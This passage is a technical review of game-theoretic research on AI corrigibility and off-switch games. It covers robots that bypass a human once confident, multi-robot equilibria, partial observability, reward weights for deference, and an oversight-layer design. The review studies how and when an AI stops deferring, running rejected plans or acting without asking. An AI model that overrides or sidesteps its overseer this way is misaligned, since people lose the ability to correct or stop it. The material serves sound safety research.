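The second assumption is that the human is rational. Freedman and Gleave argue that people will make more mistakes judging a plan with many steps than judging a single action, and that this makes the robot more likely to ignore them. They suggest that the robot ask only about small, simple actions. A commenter on the post objected that small actions aren't necessarily easy to judge. Someone approving each bit a computer sends over the internet, for example, would have little idea what she was approving.

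The same commenter thought that human irrationality matters less than a wrong model of it. A robot that knows exactly how the human errs can still learn from what she says, but it won't necessarily defer to her. In the example above, the robot knew the error rate exactly but bypassed the human when it was 99 per cent confident.

The third assumption is that asking for feedback has no downside. A household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be too annoying to use. If each question lowers the payoff by 0.1 in the off-switch example, the robot stops asking once it is more than 95 per cent sure, even if the human is perfectly rational. Freedman and Gleave do not fully solve this problem, but they point out that such a robot would still switch off if told to, and they question whether acting without asking should count as incorrigible.

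Freedman and Gleave find some reassurance in how their robots fail. The robots mostly pause or wait for more information, and are unlikely to carry out the plan the human has just rejected. They therefore propose treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. But this behaviour depends on the robot believing what the human tells it. The robot that was 99 per cent sure would expect a value of 2.58 from carrying out the rejected plan and 0 from pausing.

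### Two robots with one supervisor

Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, extend the off-switch game to two robots. Each can choose action α, choose action β, or ask the human to choose for it. The robots share a belief about which of two games they are playing and about how often the human decides rationally. When she doesn't, the model assumes she picks the worst option available. The system counts as corrigible if the only equilibrium is for both robots to ask. (In an equilibrium, neither robot can do better by changing its own choice alone.)

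In one pair of games, the human and both robots want the same thing, and each robot has a best action whatever the other robot does. But each robot's best action in one game is wrong in the other game. Suppose the robots assign probability r to the likelier game. Under the paper's payoffs, both robots asking the human can be an equilibrium only if the human is rational with probability at least 2r/(1 + r).

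| Robots' confidence in the likelier game | How often the human must be rational |
|---|---|
| 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 95% |
| 99% | 99.5% |

The robots therefore stop deferring to a human who is rational 90 per cent of the time once they are more than 82 per cent sure which game they are playing.

Dable-Heath and colleagues conclude that robots that learn from an imperfect supervisor will probably converge on what she wants and then stop being corrigible. This is a hypothesis, and they propose a way to test it in an appendix. They computed the equilibria for fixed beliefs and didn't simulate any learning. The table shows why the hypothesis is plausible for this pair of games, but learning robots might not reach these equilibria.

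In some games, each robot's best action depends on what the other does. If the robots are unsure whether they are in such a game, one of them can, under some conditions, become more willing to accept supervision as the human becomes less rational.

Dable-Heath and colleagues suggest preserving corrigibility by limiting how far the robots can move from their initial settings, which amounts to preventing the prior from washing out. They acknowledge the drawback that a robot that can't adapt will make coffee good enough for everybody but won't learn to make the best coffee for its owner.

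### When the robot knows things that the human doesn't

The human in the original off-switch game knows everything relevant to her decision. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) let the human and the robot each see only part of the situation. They find that a robot may then bypass a perfectly rational human, even though both want the same outcome.

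In their main example, a human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The robot writes code that works on only one of the two versions, and only the robot knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code has a payoff of 0, and running it has these payoffs:

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
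|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always asks, a human with version 1.0 should refuse, because running the code has an average payoff of −1. A human with version 2.0 should agree, because her average payoff is 2. The expected payoff over both cases is 1. The robot can raise this to 7/4 by asking only about the newer code and running the older code without asking, since the older code loses at most 1. The human still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, but now she refuses only the code that would crash her computer.

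Giving the human more information can make the robot defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, if the human knows only the first digit of her version number, the robot always asks her. If she knows the full number, the best plan is for the robot to run one kind of code without asking. She still benefits from knowing more, because the expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

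Garber and colleagues also prove that if one player knows everything relevant that the other knows, that player can make all the decisions without any loss. In the original game, this player is the human. But a robot that has learned her objective, and can see at least as much of the world as she can, becomes that player and never needs to defer. By the same theorem, if the robot can tell the human everything it has observed, there is an optimal plan in which it always defers. A limited communication channel does not guarantee this, and sometimes makes the robot defer less.

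Garber and colleagues worry about these plans, even though they all maximize the human's payoff, because the payoff function may leave out part of what she cares about. If it does, choosing between the two plans for deleting files means choosing between 3/4 of a point of measured payoff and the chance for her to object for reasons the payoff function doesn't include.

### Making deference an aim in itself

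If uncertainty about the objective can't sustain deference, a designer can reward deference directly. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the robot a weighted sum of five separate utilities, in descending order of weight:

1. deference, which is +1 if the robot waits for approval and −1 if it acts alone or switches itself off;
2. preserving the human's access to the off switch;
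3. truthfulness, which is +1 if everything the robot says is true and −1 otherwise;
4. caution, which penalizes actions that change what the robot could still achieve for a range of other goals;
5. usefulness at its task, which lies between −B and B.

The weights must differ enough that no gain in a lower utility can make up for a violation of a higher one. For the off-switch example, where B is 3, weights of 15, 9, 8, 7 and 1 satisfy the paper's conditions if irreversible actions incur the full caution penalty. A robot that acts alone then loses 30 points of weighted deference. If it is 99 per cent confident and the human errs 10 per cent of the time, it would gain only 0.28 from its task. So it waits, and it would wait even if it were certain. Nayebi proves that in a single round the best policy is always to defer, whatever each side knows and however often the human makes mistakes.

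The drawback is that the human has to approve everything, like the owner of the robot that asks about each mug, and loses 0.28 on average each time. Nayebi shows that a corrigible robot can also do net harm even though it defers to her, and rules this out only by assuming a vigilant human, who always switches the robot off when she should expect its action to be worse than a shutdown.

The guarantee for many rounds is much weaker. It requires the penalty for breaking a rule now to exceed anything the robot could gain from it later, which the theorem bounds by 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest possible reward per round, where γ is the discount factor. With the weights above, γ would have to be below 1/85. No other weights raise this limit above 1/9, because the smallest of the required safety margins is at most the fourth weight, which is less than a quarter of the sum of the weights. A robot with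 a discount factor this low would hardly care about anything beyond its next action. Nayebi mentions widening the gaps between the weights for more patient robots, but under this theorem that doesn't help, since larger weights also raise the largest possible reward. A patient robot with these utilities might still behave well, but the theorem doesn't show that it would.

The five utilities are also fixed, so no evidence about what the human wants will change them. If a designer measures deference or truthfulness badly, the robot will keep pursuing the wrong measure. Nayebi bounds the probability of a violation when the robot has learned the utilities slightly wrong, and regards learning them accurately as an ordinary machine learning problem. But an error the designers don't notice would be as permanent as the omission of an objective from the prior.

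Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, try to make deference selective. They leave a trained AI system unchanged and add a layer that chooses at each step whether to "play" (carry out the system's next action) or "ask". At the same time, the human chooses whether to "trust" or "oversee". She can change the action or stop the system only if the layer asks and she oversees. In the version they test, both players receive the same reward, which includes a large penalty for each unsafe action and small penalties for asking and overseeing. The AI doesn't need to be uncertain about what the human wants, and it doesn't try to learn it.

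They prove that if any joint policy avoids all unsafe actions, the safe policy with the least oversight is stable, meaning neither player can reduce the cost by changing policy alone without giving up safety. A second theorem covers a wider class of games, in which the two players' incentives follow a shared function. It shows that if the AI gains by playing instead of asking in some state, the human doesn't lose, provided she has no separate interest in being asked. This is true by definition when the players' rewards are identical, so the theorem is informative only when they differ.

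In a gridworld test, Overman and Bayati trained a system to cross a map and then added lava to the map. The simulated overseer knew which moves were unsafe but not where the goal was, and replaced dangerous moves with random safe ones. The share of violations fell from about 15 per cent to zero during training, and the players ended up using oversight on about 28 per cent of steps. In a second test, based on 144 office and household tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock, a language model played each role. On tasks held back from training, the AI asked at 99.4 per cent of risky steps and 3.9 per cent of safe ones. Overman and Bayati leave tests with real people to future work.

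Their design requires someone to specify in advance which actions are unsafe. The AI learns to ask where the specification imposes a penalty, so it has no reason to ask about a danger that the designers overlooked. The human can't step in then either, because the AI bypasses her when it chooses to play.

The AI's confidence still affects how often it asks. In the gridworld, an unsafe move loses 50 points, while asking and overseeing together lose 0.2. Ignoring effects on later steps, asking is worthwhile only if the AI estimates the risk of a violation at more than 0.4 per cent. An AI that wrongly learned that a step was safe would stop asking there, just as a CIRL robot stops asking when it is sure what the human wants.
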